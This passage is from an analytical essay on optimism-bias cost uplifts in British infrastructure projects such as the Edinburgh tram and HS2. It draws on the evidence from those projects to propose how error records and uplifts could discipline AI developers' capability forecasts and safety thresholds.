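The clearest deception in Edinburgh involved the risk allowance that remained after the uplift had gone. In February 2008, the expected price of the work rose by a net £18.65 million. In a spreadsheet, a senior manager cut the risk allowance by the same amount, from just under £49 million to £30.3 million, so the total didn't change. A new risk manager objected in writing that the risks had not gone away. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry concluded that the real purpose of the cut was to keep the price within budget.

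At about the same time, tie switched its risk allowance from P90 to P80, which lowered it from £31 million to £28 million. P80 is a common standard, and the inquiry would not have objected if tie had used it from the start. But tie made the change after the council had approved the project, and did not draw the council's attention to it.

After the contracts were signed, the risk manager's superiors told him to remove another £1.3 million. He could not do this with the spreadsheet's formulas, so he typed fixed numbers over them. He emailed colleagues that this would help get the result past the council, "as I doubt they will notice what I have done". The inquiry found an intention to conceal. The sum was tiny compared with the eventual overrun, but the inquiry thought the attitude behind its removal had contributed to the overrun.

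Other mistakes look honest, or at least ordinary. In December 2007, tie's staff misunderstood the agreement and believed they had passed the risk of design changes to the builders. The inquiry accepted that the official guidance was flawed and that a natural reading of it could produce unjustified reductions. Flyvbjerg and Budzier judged that tie's approach was broadly similar to that of comparable projects. Flyvbjerg had found the same habits when he interviewed British transport planners for his 2004 guidance. Local authorities emphasised a scheme's merits to "pass the test", and most interviewees attributed this to routine more than to any intent to cheat.

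It is harder to tell why tie chose the road class. The risk manager's remark suggests a motive, but tie also cited expert advice. The inquiry's chairman reported only an "impression" that tie had wanted to avoid an allowance because of its effect on the estimated cost.

The inquiry could distinguish deception from error only because it had the emails and the original spreadsheet files. The typed-over formulas are hard to see in a printout or a PDF. Outsiders who study AI developers have mostly had published documents, in which a deliberately skewed number looks the same as an honest mistake.

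### High Speed 2

The officials behind High Speed 2 (HS2), a railway meant to link London with Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds, also reduced their uplift. *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making* (Moran and Shreedhar, 2024) describes how they started with the highest suggested value, listed the risks behind it, and lowered it as they found ways to control each one. By 2020, the estimated cost of the whole project had risen from about £50 billion to £106 billion.

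The procedure in this account is essentially the one HM Treasury recommends, so nothing here suggests dishonesty. Moran and Shreedhar object to the procedure itself, because people who are optimistic about a project will also be optimistic about their plans for controlling its risks. Reducing the uplift therefore brings back the bias it was meant to remove.

The HS2 figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The cost of the main civil construction rose 85%, from £5.75 billion to £10.67 billion, and Moran and Shreedhar stress that this exceeds even the Treasury's highest recommended uplift, 66%. However, that upper bound is a historical average, so many projects should be expected to exceed it. Even the full uplift would have been too small for this work, and the figures don't show how much of the shortfall came from reducing it.

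Moran and Shreedhar would stop officials from lowering an uplift on the grounds that they have identified the risks. Flyvbjerg would allow reductions backed by hard evidence, such as a team's documented record of beating the average. But he told the Edinburgh inquiry that he had never seen such a reduction prove justified.

Sometimes the guidance itself reduced the uplift. Transport guidance from 2006 set the uplift for rail at 66% in the earliest stage and 6% by detailed design. The 6% figure matches the target Mott MacDonald had set for well-managed projects, but the guidance made it a default that planners could use without showing that their projects were well managed.

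### Lowering the estimate and spending the uplift

A planner who expects an uplift can also lower the estimate in advance. To cancel an uplift u, the planner lowers the estimate by u ÷ (1 + u). For the hospital's 51% uplift, that is a cut of about 34%, from £100 million to £66 million. A smaller cut, to £92 million, gives a corrected estimate of £139 million. The five reductions in the Treasury's example produce the same figure, but the cut does not require anyone to verify anything. Neither the tram nor HS2 is a clear example of this practice. It would be hard to detect, because an estimate lowered on purpose looks just like an optimistic one.

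A team may also treat the uplift as money to spend. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance described this as moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Local authorities were especially prone to it because the national government paid for most large schemes, so a region got the benefits while taxpayers everywhere shared the overrun. The department also knew less than the project team about what the work should cost.

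Spending the uplift would also distort the error record. If a hospital that could have cost £120 million costs £139 million because the money was available, the uplift looks accurate, and the next hospital gets the same uplift. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that his remedies are to make the extra money hard to draw on and to write contracts in which the builder shares both savings and overruns.

### The same routes in AI

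No AI developer applies an uplift to its capability forecasts, so none can have gamed one. But developers have done several things that would shrink or cancel an uplift if they applied one.

| Route in British projects | Equivalent in AI | Seen in AI so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking credit for untested controls | Claiming credit for untested safeguards | Yes, apparently by mistake |
| Choosing a milder project class | Choosing benchmarks that are easier to predict | Conjecture |
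| Lowering the estimate in advance | Shading the forecast | One ambiguous case |
| Changing the standard after approval | Moving a capability threshold | Yes, with disputed motives |
| Spending the uplift | Testing less because the correction will cover mistakes | Conjecture |

The best example of untested credit is Anthropic's biological weapons filters, which the company left turned off on its contractor platforms for almost a year. A rule like the Treasury's might have given the filters a reduction factor of 1.0 while they were not running. Anthropic later disclosed the failure, which suggests that it was an oversight.

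A reduction rule would give developers much more to argue about. In the invented example from the previous section, a developer forecasts a time horizon of 16 hours. Its largest past error implies an uplift of 250%, which raises the forecast to 56 hours, above the threshold of 40. Suppose the developer argues that weak prompting caused half of its past errors and that it has since fixed the problem. The uplift falls to 125% and the corrected forecast to 36 hours, so the safety case holds. Nobody has measured what share of forecast errors weak prompting causes, so a reviewer could not confirm or refute the claim.

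Developers may be tempted to choose benchmarks whose results are easy to predict, whether or not the model scores well on them. Suppose the same developer adds six forecasts of routine test results to its record of fourteen, and all six prove exactly right. The P80 ratio drops from 2.4 to 1.8, and the corrected forecast from 38.4 hours to 28.8, although the developer has become no better at predicting dangerous capabilities. The few numerical predictions developers have published already concern fairly predictable quantities. This is not gaming, because no uplift depended on them, but it shows how easily a record can fill up with unsuitable forecasts.

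Anthropic's August 2026 statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research is an ambiguous case of shading. The statement was more reassuring than the private version of the same report, but Anthropic may only have rounded an uncertain number.

Raising a threshold has the same effect as lowering the forecast. In the example, raising the threshold from 40 hours to 60 would let the safety case hold even with the largest past error applied. Anthropic has revised thresholds and OpenAI has revised its framework, possibly for good reasons, because early thresholds were often vague. The switch from P90 to P80 in Edinburgh was also defensible, except for its timing and the failure to disclose it.

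Moral hazard takes a different form in AI, because a higher forecast doesn't give anyone extra money to spend. Instead, staff who know a reviewer will multiply their claimed failure rate by ten may look less hard for failures themselves. There is no evidence of this yet.

### Controls

A developer could register its forecasts with an outsider before training starts. It would record the test and its version, the date for checking the result, the reference class, the percentile and the threshold. This would expose a late change like the one from P90 to P80. The developer should also register the working calculation, given what the fixed numbers in tie's spreadsheet concealed.

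Lodging forecasts penalizes shading over time but doesn't prevent it. If a developer halves an honest forecast, the ratio of outturn to forecast doubles, which raises the uplift on later forecasts. But the penalty comes only after the outturn, too late for the first model. It also falls mainly on developers with short records, because one large ratio among fifty barely moves P80. To stop developers from padding the record, someone else should choose which tests they must forecast.

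An independent keeper of the error record could do that and also calculate the uplift. But outsiders can miss a lot, as they did in Edinburgh. Government reviewers called tie's risk monitoring "impressive" and endorsed its allowance. After the contracts were signed, the reviewers were surprised to learn that the work on pipes and cables was only 60% complete. A tie director withheld two slides showing design delays from a briefing for Audit Scotland, the public spending watchdog. Audit Scotland routinely destroyed its records after six years, so the inquiry could not establish whether tie had actively misled the watchdog.

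Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that good evidence matters more than the review process, and add that expert reviewers can be optimistic too. A keeper would therefore need a right to see the underlying documents. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry recommended that Scottish ministers consider a legal duty of disclosure towards reviewers, like the one customers owe their insurers. It also suggested they consider making individuals pay damages for knowingly misleading reports, and creating a criminal offence.

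Reducing an uplift should require stricter evidence than a description of better methods. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance suggests a test for planners who say their budget already allows for risk. If it does, the budget should be visibly higher than those of similar past projects, for example in cost per mile. Similarly, an AI developer that claims to have corrected its own optimism should be able to show that its forecasts have risen relative to a simple trend. If it claims to have improved its prompting, a keeper of the uplifts could wait before reducing one until outside testers had retested several of the developer's models and found smaller gains than before. A check on safeguards would have to include whether they were switched on everywhere.

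Penalties for repeated error have to allow for chance. If a P80 uplift is right, one outcome in five will exceed the corrected forecast. Across ten independent forecasts, this would happen twice on average, and the chance of it happening five or more times is only about 3%. A regulator that stepped in at five would seldom punish a well-calibrated developer. If a developer's outcomes exceeded its corrected forecasts half the time, the regulator would catch it in about 62% of cases. But real errors are correlated, so one year of unexpectedly fast progress could push several developers over the limit at once.

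Severe penalties for wrong forecasts would also encourage developers to be vague. A developer can't miss a forecast that it never states as a number, and "may meet the threshold" is already common wording. It would be better to punish developers heavily for failing to give forecasts or concealing changes, and to respond to honest errors with a larger uplift.

### Secrecy and the state laws

All of these controls require someone outside the company to see its forecasts. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can allow this, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment for much of the conclusion. The public could likewise have to rely on an outside reviewer's judgment of a company's error record.

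However, an error record can reveal less than that assessment did. To calculate an uplift, a keeper needs the forecast, the actual result and the rules for comparing them, but not the training methods behind them. The keeper could publish only the ratios. A developer that wanted to keep its forecast private for now could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast document. The code doesn't reveal the forecast, but anyone who receives the document later can check that it hasn't changed. The developer would have to say how many forecasts it had lodged, because otherwise it could lodge ten and reveal only the best.

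Three state laws provide partial support. None of them appears to require developers to score their past capability forecasts.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to move a threshold quietly. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest forecast is not an offence even if it turns out badly wrong. A deliberately skewed forecast would be difficult to prosecute without internal documents. Whistleblower protections could help, since tie's own risk manager raised the objections to its figures.

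SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Five years is long enough to check most one-year forecasts, but it may be too short for an investigation, as Audit Scotland's six-year retention period was.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which could provide outturns for claims about safeguards. The law also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which could in principle keep an error record. Fines for breaching the law's duties reach $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual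 revenue, and $3 million for later ones. The fines do not apply to bad forecasts.

Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to independent verification, because it requires annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. If the auditors check whether a company has followed its own framework, they will look at forecasting errors only if the company has promised in the framework to record them. California law would bind the company to that promise, and the Illinois auditors could check whether the company had kept it. But the company could later withdraw the promise if it published a justification.

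## How uplifts are revised as data accumulate

The Department for Transport commissioned two studies to update its uplifts, a 2015 report on rail projects and a 2020 report on transport schemes generally. Both covered far more projects than the original studies. But the researchers also measured overruns from different starting points, so the old and new percentages are not directly comparable. Revised uplifts for AI forecasts would present the same problem, and there would be much less time to collect data between revisions.

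### The 2015 rail study

Before De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues published *Optimism Bias Study* in 2015, transport guidance set five rail uplifts, one for each planning stage: 66%, 50%, 40%, 18% and 6%. The first and last came from Mott MacDonald's 2002 review, and officials had extrapolated the three in between. The team calculated new uplifts from 2,050 projects run by Network Rail, which operates Britain's railway network. Most of the projects were small, with a median final cost of £509,000. The new uplifts were 64% for the first two stages, then 18%, 9% and 4%.

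The drop from 40% to 18% at the third stage comes mostly from a change of baseline. The old uplift applied to the base cost, the single most likely figure with no allowance for risk, while the new one applies to the result of a quantified risk assessment. In that assessment, planners list a project's risks, give each a probability and a range of costs, and combine them by computer simulation. Costs have more room to rise than to fall, so the average simulated cost is usually higher than the base cost and needs a smaller uplift.

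De Reyck and colleagues argued that good risk assessment could eventually replace uplifts at the last three stages. At the fifth stage, final costs exceeded the risk-adjusted estimates by an average of only 4%. They attributed the remaining error to overconfident planners, who set the ranges for individual risks too narrowly, and suggested training them to set wider ones. They recommended that Network Rail keep using uplifts at every stage until the training worked. The case for replacing uplifts was weaker at the third stage, where renewals (projects that maintain existing track and equipment) carried out by a consortium still overran by 33%.

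The 64% figure is less reliable than the sample size suggests, because Network Rail's records gave only cost totals that already included an allowance for risk. The researchers assumed that planners had followed company guidelines and added 60% at the first stage. Final costs exceeded these totals by 3% on average, and 1.60 × 1.03 is about 1.65, so nearly all of the uplift is the assumed allowance. If planners had typically added 40%, the same records would have given an uplift of about 44%. An AI developer could avoid this problem by recording each forecast before and after correction.

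The old allowances may also have affected the final costs. About 26% of projects cost exactly the first-stage total, which suggests that teams spent the whole allowance or cut the work to fit it. De Reyck and colleagues therefore advised against adding uplifts to individual project budgets. Uplifts are also harder to revise when some of the final costs depend on the previous uplift.

The researchers also discarded all projects from before 2009, because these no longer represented how Network Rail estimated costs. The company had introduced a standard method between 2006 and 2008, and the older projects, though of the right type, had significantly different overruns.

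Even so, the revision was slow. The researchers finished collecting data in May 2014, and the Department for Transport planned to put the new values into its guidance in November 2016. The study left out a large group of enhancement projects that were still under way, because a project can't enter a reference class until its final cost is known.

### The 2020 update

Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's, then updated the whole set of transport uplifts. The table compares its results with Flyvbjerg's from 2004. Both sets apply to estimates made at the full business case, around the time of final approval.

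| Class | Projects, 2004 | Projects, 2020 | P50, 2004 | P50, 2020 | P80, 2004 | P80, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

The P50 uplift for rail fell by more than half, while the P80 barely changed. A £300 million metro would have needed a P50 budget of £420 million under the old figures and £357 million under the new ones. For roads, the P50 rose by one percentage point and the P80 by 15. The larger class covers projects from 1964 to 2011, so much of the change probably comes from adding other projects from the same decades. The drop in the rail P50 therefore doesn't show that rail estimates improved after 2004.

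The extra data also changed which features of a project seemed to affect overruns. In 2004, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found that project type had no significant effect once they accounted for duration. In the 2020 data, schemes planned to take three years overran by about 13% and ten-year schemes by about 30%, but this trend was not significant once the analysts accounted for project type. The earlier study measured duration from decision to opening and the later one used planned duration, which may explain part of the reversal. A reviewer who split the classes by duration in 2004 would have had good evidence for it, but would have had to reconsider the split in 2020.

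The department also supplied records of 5,294 completed Network Rail projects, but Oxford Global Projects kept them out of the main rail class. The projects had a median size of £650,000, and most involved maintaining or improving existing lines. Oxford Global Projects recommended keeping the 2015 uplifts for rail projects under £7 million and using the new ones for anything larger.

### Comparing the new data with the old guidance

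The department asked academics to review the update. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) compared the average overruns in the new data with the uplifts then in force. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the uplift in the guidance and the second is the measured average. A dash means the review gives no comparison.

| Project type | Strategic outline case | Outline case | Full business case |
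|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 44% / 48% | 15% / 25% | 3% / 22% |
| Rail | 66% / 56% | 18% / 33% | 4% / 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 66% / 55% | 23% / 32% | 6% / 28% |
| Buildings | 51% / 70% | – | 6% / 44% |
| IT | 200% / 69% | – | – |

For transport schemes, the two sets of percentages are fairly close at the earliest stage and far apart at the last. The reviewers attribute this to different baselines. The guidance added its uplift to the risk-adjusted estimate where there was one, whereas Oxford Global Projects measured every overrun from the base cost.

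Suppose a road has a base cost of £100 million, which a risk assessment raises to £115 million. The old 3% uplift on the £115 million gives £118.5 million, and a 22% uplift on the base cost gives £122 million. The corrected estimates differ by only £3.5 million despite the gap of 19 percentage points between the uplifts.

However, the baselines probably don't explain the whole gap. If they did, risk assessments would have to add about 9% to the cost of a road at the outline case and 18% at the full business case, and about 13% and 25% for rail. But an allowance for risk should normally shrink as a design becomes more settled. Some of this pattern may arise because fewer schemes had a risk assessment at the outline case. The old road uplifts of 44% and 3% are also Mott MacDonald's upper and lower bounds for standard civil engineering, and the lower bound was a target for well-managed projects,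 so part of the gap may be the difference between a target and a measured result.

The IT uplift was wrong by much more. The 200% figure came from a single ship lift, and the new class contained 5,303 IT projects. For a £10 million system at the earliest stage, the corrected cost would have been £30 million under the guidance and £16.9 million under the new data. De Reyck and colleagues suspected that the 200% figure was no longer accurate, "or perhaps never was". The figure was still in transport guidance in January 2021, more than 17 years after HM Treasury published it.

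### What the peer review could and couldn't check

The reviewers judged the analysis rigorous and its findings well supported, but they could not repeat it because the project data were confidential. The resulting curves are public in the Department for Transport's *TAG* workbook, but they aren't enough to check how the consultants classified the projects or calculated the overruns. The review was also not fully independent, because three of the four reviewers had written the 2015 study, whose uplifts the update recommended keeping for small rail projects.

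De Reyck and colleagues asked for an out-of-sample test, in which analysts calculate uplifts from some of the projects and check how well they predict the overruns of the rest. They also suggested dropping projects at random and recalculating the uplifts to see how much each one depended on a few cases. The 2020 update contains neither test. It includes the claim that 20 to 30 similar projects make a robust class, which the reviewers wanted supported by a comparison of forecasts and final costs since 2004.

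The reviewers' other main objection was to the use of medians. At the full business case, the median rail overrun is 19% and the average is 30%. Like the P50 uplifts of 2004, the median would leave a department short of money across many schemes. The consultants recommended averages for economic appraisal but still offered the median as a low figure for contingency. Their averages also leave out the lowest and highest 5% of overruns. The reviewers pointed out that extreme results are part of the risk, and that dropping them could make future forecasts less reliable. Such trimming would be especially harmful in an uplift for dangerous capabilities, because a safety case most needs to cover the largest underestimates.

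### Oddities in the tables

The P80 uplifts in the 2020 update follow a surprisingly regular pattern.

| Class | Full business case | Outline case | Strategic outline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 60% | 77% | 121% |
| Roads | 47% | 64% | 108% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 62% | 79% | 123% |
| Buildings | 84% | 101% | 145% |
| Rolling stock | 64% | 81% | 125% |
| IT | 50% | 60% | 111% |
| Land and property | 11% | 62% | 116% |

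In the first five classes, the P80 is exactly 17 points higher at the outline case than at the full business case, and another 44 points higher at the strategic outline case. The two increases are different for IT but also total 61 points, and only land and property has a different total. The separate class for British bridges and tunnels contains only six projects, yet its P80 also rises by 17 and then 44 points. Most of the P80 uplifts for delays are also 17 points higher at the outline case.

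Real data from such different projects would be very unlikely to produce identical steps. The analysts most likely measured the difference between stages once, in a pooled set of projects, and added it to each class. Oxford Global Projects doesn't describe doing this. It does give reasons why the medians stay the same from stage to stage while the high percentiles change. Planners tend to stick close to their first estimate, many risks remain until construction, and only a minority of projects undergo a major change of scope. These could explain why the worst overruns shrink as planning advances, but not why they shrink by the same number of points for a railway and an office building.

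The peer reviewers noticed related signs in the accompanying spreadsheet, where some values for different stages matched to 13 decimal places. They also doubted that medians stay constant, because their own rail data showed a significant difference between the first two stages. If the increments are shared, the early-stage uplift for each class is based on that class's final-stage data plus one shared increment. That may be a sensible approximation when early estimates are scarce, but users of the uplift need to know about it.

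The figures for operating costs contain a plainer error. A summary table gives average overruns of 70% for roads, 1% for rail and 23% for both combined, but a later table gives 23% for roads, 70% for rail and 1% combined. The combined average should lie between the road and rail averages unless the two bridges also in the pool shift it a lot. Weighted by the 23 road and 49 rail projects, the summary table's averages combine to 23%, as it reports. The later table's combine to about 55%, not 1%, so its labels are almost certainly wrong.

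Even the first table may mix up the classes. The list of projects behind it labels the Atlanta metro as a road and the Jinan–Qingdao Highway as rail. The tables also disagree on IT benefits, which exceed forecasts by 21% on average in one and fall short by 21% in another. The reviewers used the positive figure and concluded that IT forecasts had understated the benefits, but that figure may be missing a minus sign.

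### Current guidance

The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) adopts most of the new averages. At the three business-case stages, the uplifts are 56%, 33% and 30% for rail, and 69%, 50% and 42% for IT. The road uplifts are 46%, 23% and 20%, because the department used data only from British roads. The department's web page for this guidance lists the May 2024 edition as the previous version, so the current *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* may contain different figures.

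All of these uplifts apply to the base cost. Planners also carry out a risk assessment for any scheme above £5 million, but they now report either the risk-adjusted cost or the uplifted cost instead of combining the two adjustments. The department expects the uplifted cost to be the higher of the two, and the one planners report in most cases. It considers some uplift necessary even when planners understand the individual risks well, because there may be risks they haven't identified. The guidance has moved in the opposite direction from the 2015 researchers, who had hoped that risk assessment would make late-stage uplifts unnecessary.

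The mislabelled table did not lead to a mistaken official uplift, because the department decided not to adopt uplifts for operating costs. It considered them less reliable than those for construction. Planners must instead test how sensitive their case is to higher operating costs and justify any adjustment they make, or their decision not to make one.

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) directs officials to base adjustments for optimism bias on their organisation's average past forecast errors, or those of similar public bodies. They may then reduce the adjustment in proportion to the risks they prevent. The remaining adjustment goes into the contingency estimate, but officials should typically not give this money directly to the project. This guidance sets no schedule for remeasuring the errors, so a department could follow it while using a very old record of them.

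### How quickly an AI reference class would expire

The 2020 road class includes projects from 1954 to 2019. Pooling them is defensible if overruns changed little in size over those 65 years, although the peer reviewers still asked the consultants to report any trend they found. AI benchmarks don't last as long. When FrontierMath's hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

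The tier was useful for about 14 months. If a developer had forecast its score on the tier one year ahead, every month from the launch, it could have checked only three of those forecasts before the tier saturated, and all three would have covered almost the same year of progress. Consecutive three-month forecasts would have produced four errors. The tier would have saturated well before the class accumulated the 14 independent errors that Wilks' formula requires for a 95% confidence bound on P80.

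Forecast errors from just before a benchmark saturates are also misleading. No model can score above 100%, so the actual score can exceed a forecast of 90% by at most a factor of 1.11. An uplift calculated from ratios of scores therefore shrinks as scores approach 100%, even if forecasters are no better at predicting progress. Using odds instead removes this limit but makes the errors unstable. On a test with 50 problems, solving 49 instead of 48 roughly doubles the odds of success, so a single problem can determine the size of the error.

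A reference class can also become outdated when forecasters change their method, as Network Rail did. Suppose a developer's one-year forecasts of time horizons are too low by a factor of 2.4 because the developer assumes a doubling every seven months instead of every four. If the developer switches to the four-month trend and the reviewer still multiplies its forecasts by 2.4, they will be too high by about that factor. De Reyck and colleagues could discard the old projects and still have 2,050 left, but a developer with 14 past forecast errors might have only two or three left after doing the same.

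Finally, the pace of progress may change, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic. A developer learns the error of a one-year forecast only after the year has passed, so an uplift always reflects an earlier pace. Suppose that time horizons double twice in the first year, three times in the second and four and a half times in the third, and that a developer always forecasts the same number of doublings as in the previous year. Its forecast is too low by one doubling for the second year and by one and a half for the third. An uplift based on the second year's error raises the third year's forecast by one doubling, which leaves it half a doubling too low, or a factor of about 1.4. Uplifts set this way will remain too small for as long as progress keeps accelerating like this.

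A reviewer can recalculate such an uplift in minutes, so there is little reason not to revise it after every new outturn. Each new Anthropic Risk Report, for example, could use the latest figure. The 2015 rail study was to be adopted two and a half years after its data collection ended, which is about twice as long as FrontierMath's hardest tier was useful.

Deciding when to discard old errors is harder, and a developer could abuse that decision by declaring its worst years out of date. A reviewer could therefore set a rule in advance, such as reviewing the whole class after two results in a row exceed the corrected P80 forecast. If the uplift is right and the errors are independent, any given pair of consecutive results has a 4% chance of triggering a review. Over eight quarterly results, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22%. That seems acceptable if the rule only prompts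 a review, but a rule that automatically discarded the old record would need a stricter test.

### Units that might last longer

British analysts can compare projects from different decades because they express overruns as percentages of cost in constant prices. They still have to adjust for construction costs rising faster than general prices. From 1993 to 2018, civil engineering costs rose by 4.0% a year, according to Oxford Global Projects, while general prices rose by 1.9%. Over 25 years, this made construction about two-thirds more expensive relative to general prices. The Department for Transport now tells planners to assume that construction costs will rise 2.1 percentage points a year faster than general prices, unless they have a better forecast.

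For AI, time horizons are an obvious candidate because they have no maximum. But measuring longer horizons requires new, longer tasks, and METR was already short of them in early 2026. Without them, time horizons become as hard to measure as scores on a saturated benchmark.

A combined index of many benchmarks stays useful longer than any single benchmark, because its maintainers can replace saturated tests with harder ones. Each new test has to overlap with the old ones for a while, so that the same models have scores on both. The main weakness of an index, which pretraining loss shares, is that a developer could predict it accurately and still misjudge a dangerous skill such as hacking.

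A result's percentile in the forecaster's own distribution has no unit, so it would remain comparable when one benchmark replaced another. Prieto used this measure for the Metaculus tournament. It requires developers to assign probabilities to a full range of outcomes, which they rarely do in public.

Forecasting dates may be the most practical choice. A developer could predict how many months will pass before a model reaches a fixed score on a benchmark. The ratio of the actual wait to the predicted one would remain usable after the benchmark was saturated, and could be put in the same class as ratios from the benchmarks that succeed it. The fixed scores should be well below the maximum, and the predicted waits should be similar in length. A developer that made five such forecasts a year, each about a year ahead, could have 15 errors after roughly four years, though the errors would not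 all be independent.

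## Whether uplifts made UK estimates more accurate

British transport projects appear to have kept much closer to their budgets since HM Treasury introduced uplifts in 2003, but it is less clear that uplifts were the reason. Other reforms began in the same years, and the best-known study compares two very different groups of projects. The studies also don't separate the uplift from the rest of each budget.

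### The fall from 38% to 5%

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 large transport projects, 39 in the UK and 68 in the US. Each cost more than $100 million, won approval after 2003 and finished before 2019. Park treats all the British projects as having used reference class forecasting, while the American ones relied on computer simulations of their risks. British departments keep project records for only about six years, so Park took the "before" figures from Mott MacDonald's 2002 review.

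| British projects | Average overrun before 2003 | Average overrun after 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 47% (39 projects) | 4% (31 projects) |
| Privately financed | 1% (11 projects) | 9% (8 projects) |
| All | 38% (50 projects) | 5% (39 projects) |

Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, while Mott MacDonald's conventional projects were mostly buildings and unusual civil engineering works. Roads tend to overrun less than other transport projects.

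The estimates also come from different stages. Mott MacDonald mostly measured overruns from early business cases, with contingencies removed, whereas Park measured them from the budget at construction approval, with contingencies included. Both of Park's choices make overruns look smaller. In Mott MacDonald's data, measuring from a later stage cut the average overrun from 38% to 21%.

Even with matching samples, smaller overruns wouldn't prove that anyone was forecasting better. If final costs still exceeded planners' unadjusted estimates by 38% on average, adding 31% to every estimate would cut the average overrun to about 5%, because 1.38 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 1.05.

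The same arithmetic works for roads with real uplifts. Roads in Flyvbjerg's international sample overran by 20.4% on average. If planners had added his P50 uplift of 15% to those estimates, the average overrun would have been 4.7%. Park found the same average for the 35 British road projects. The match is partly luck, since Park's average has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The calculation still shows that an uplift could have produced Park's result without any improvement in the underlying estimates.

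That would still have been useful, because an uplift is meant to correct the average error. But the uplifts in these budgets may have been much smaller than 15%. Transport guidance in force by 2020 added only 3% to a road's risk-adjusted cost at the final business case. If planners used that figure, the uplift can explain very little of the fall, most of which must come from the risk allowances, the different samples or better management.

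An average also doesn't show the errors on individual projects. The British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, and half finished at least 5% under.

### The American comparison

Estimates may have been improving even without uplifts, so Park compared the British projects with the American ones. British officials aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. American officials aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of their projects stayed within budget. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the same 70% level (P70), the British projects were 4.7% under budget on average, while the American projects were 7.7% over.

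The American shortfall is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Chance could more easily explain the British result, because budgets with a true 50% chance of holding would do at least this well about one time in ten. P50 budgets that hold much more than half the time are too high, which is also a forecasting error. Park, however, describes the extra 12 percentage points as exceeding the target.

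The comparison has no American figures from before 2003, so it can't show whether the gap between the two countries grew after Britain adopted uplifts. Park relies on earlier tests in which British and American projects did not differ significantly, although British and foreign roads appeared to differ in the larger 2020 data. When Park compared only roads, the difference in overruns was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

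Both groups also leave out cancelled projects, which may include some of the worst. None of this shows that uplifts failed. The British budgets were about right on average, but we can't tell from the study how much of that was due to uplifts.

### What changed on English roads

Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, avoids some of these problems by studying one type of project under one organisation. His data cover all 138 major road schemes that opened in England between 2001 and 2016. They probably include many of Park's British roads, so the two studies are not independent.

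For the 116 schemes with known construction dates, he compared the final cost with the forecast made at the final decision to build. The standard deviation in the table measures how widely the overruns varied around their average.

| Construction started | Schemes | Median overrun | Average overrun | Standard deviation | On or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 or earlier | 78 | 11.5% | 18.2% | 33.4 points | 28% |
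| 2008 or later | 38 | −6.0% | −10.7% | 15.3 points | 74% |

The narrower spread is better evidence of real improvement than the lower average. A uniform uplift of about 32% would have moved the average from 18.2% to −10.7%, but reduced the standard deviation only to about 25 points. Something else must have made the schemes more predictable or kept the worst ones out of the later group. For example, schemes still under construction at the end of 2016 are missing from that group, and slow schemes may also be expensive.

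Chapman credits reforms made between 2005 and 2007 by the Department for Transport and the Highways Agency, which built the roads. They revised their assumptions about construction inflation, which a parliamentary committee had blamed for 45% of the variation in costs. They also required independent reviews of larger schemes, brought contractors in earlier and set up a centre for project management. He thinks the case for crediting the Treasury's guidance is weak, though in discussing it he focuses more on benefits and risk management than on uplifts.

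The timing fits his explanation slightly better. Schemes approved between 2004 and 2007 should already have had uplifts, yet they fall in the group with large overruns. That group also includes schemes approved before the uplifts, so an earlier improvement may be hidden. A recession also began around the time of the split, and contractors short of work may have charged less.

The Department for Transport applied uplifts only to costs, so forecasts of benefits offer a useful comparison. For schemes that opened between 2001 and 2008, planners forecast a median of £4.20 in benefits for every £1 of cost, but later evaluations found £3.00. For schemes that opened between 2009 and 2016, the forecast was £4.60 and the evaluation found £2.70. So benefit forecasts apparently got worse while cost forecasts improved. This is evidence against a general decline in optimism, but it can't separate the effect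 of uplifts from that of the agency's reforms, which also targeted costs.

The improvement did not extend to every large project. Ten of the 11 road schemes forecast to cost £150 million or more cost less than forecast, but over the same period the Edinburgh tram went far over budget, and HS2's estimated cost later doubled. Road builders may find it easier to learn from past errors than the builders of a city's first modern tram line, because they repeat similar work under a permanent organisation.

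### Results in other countries

Cantarelli and colleagues' review found generally favourable results, but many of the tests were retrospective. Researchers calculated what reference class forecasting would have predicted for finished projects and compared that with the original estimates. Such tests show whether the calculation would have made estimates more accurate, but not how planners behave when they know an uplift is coming.

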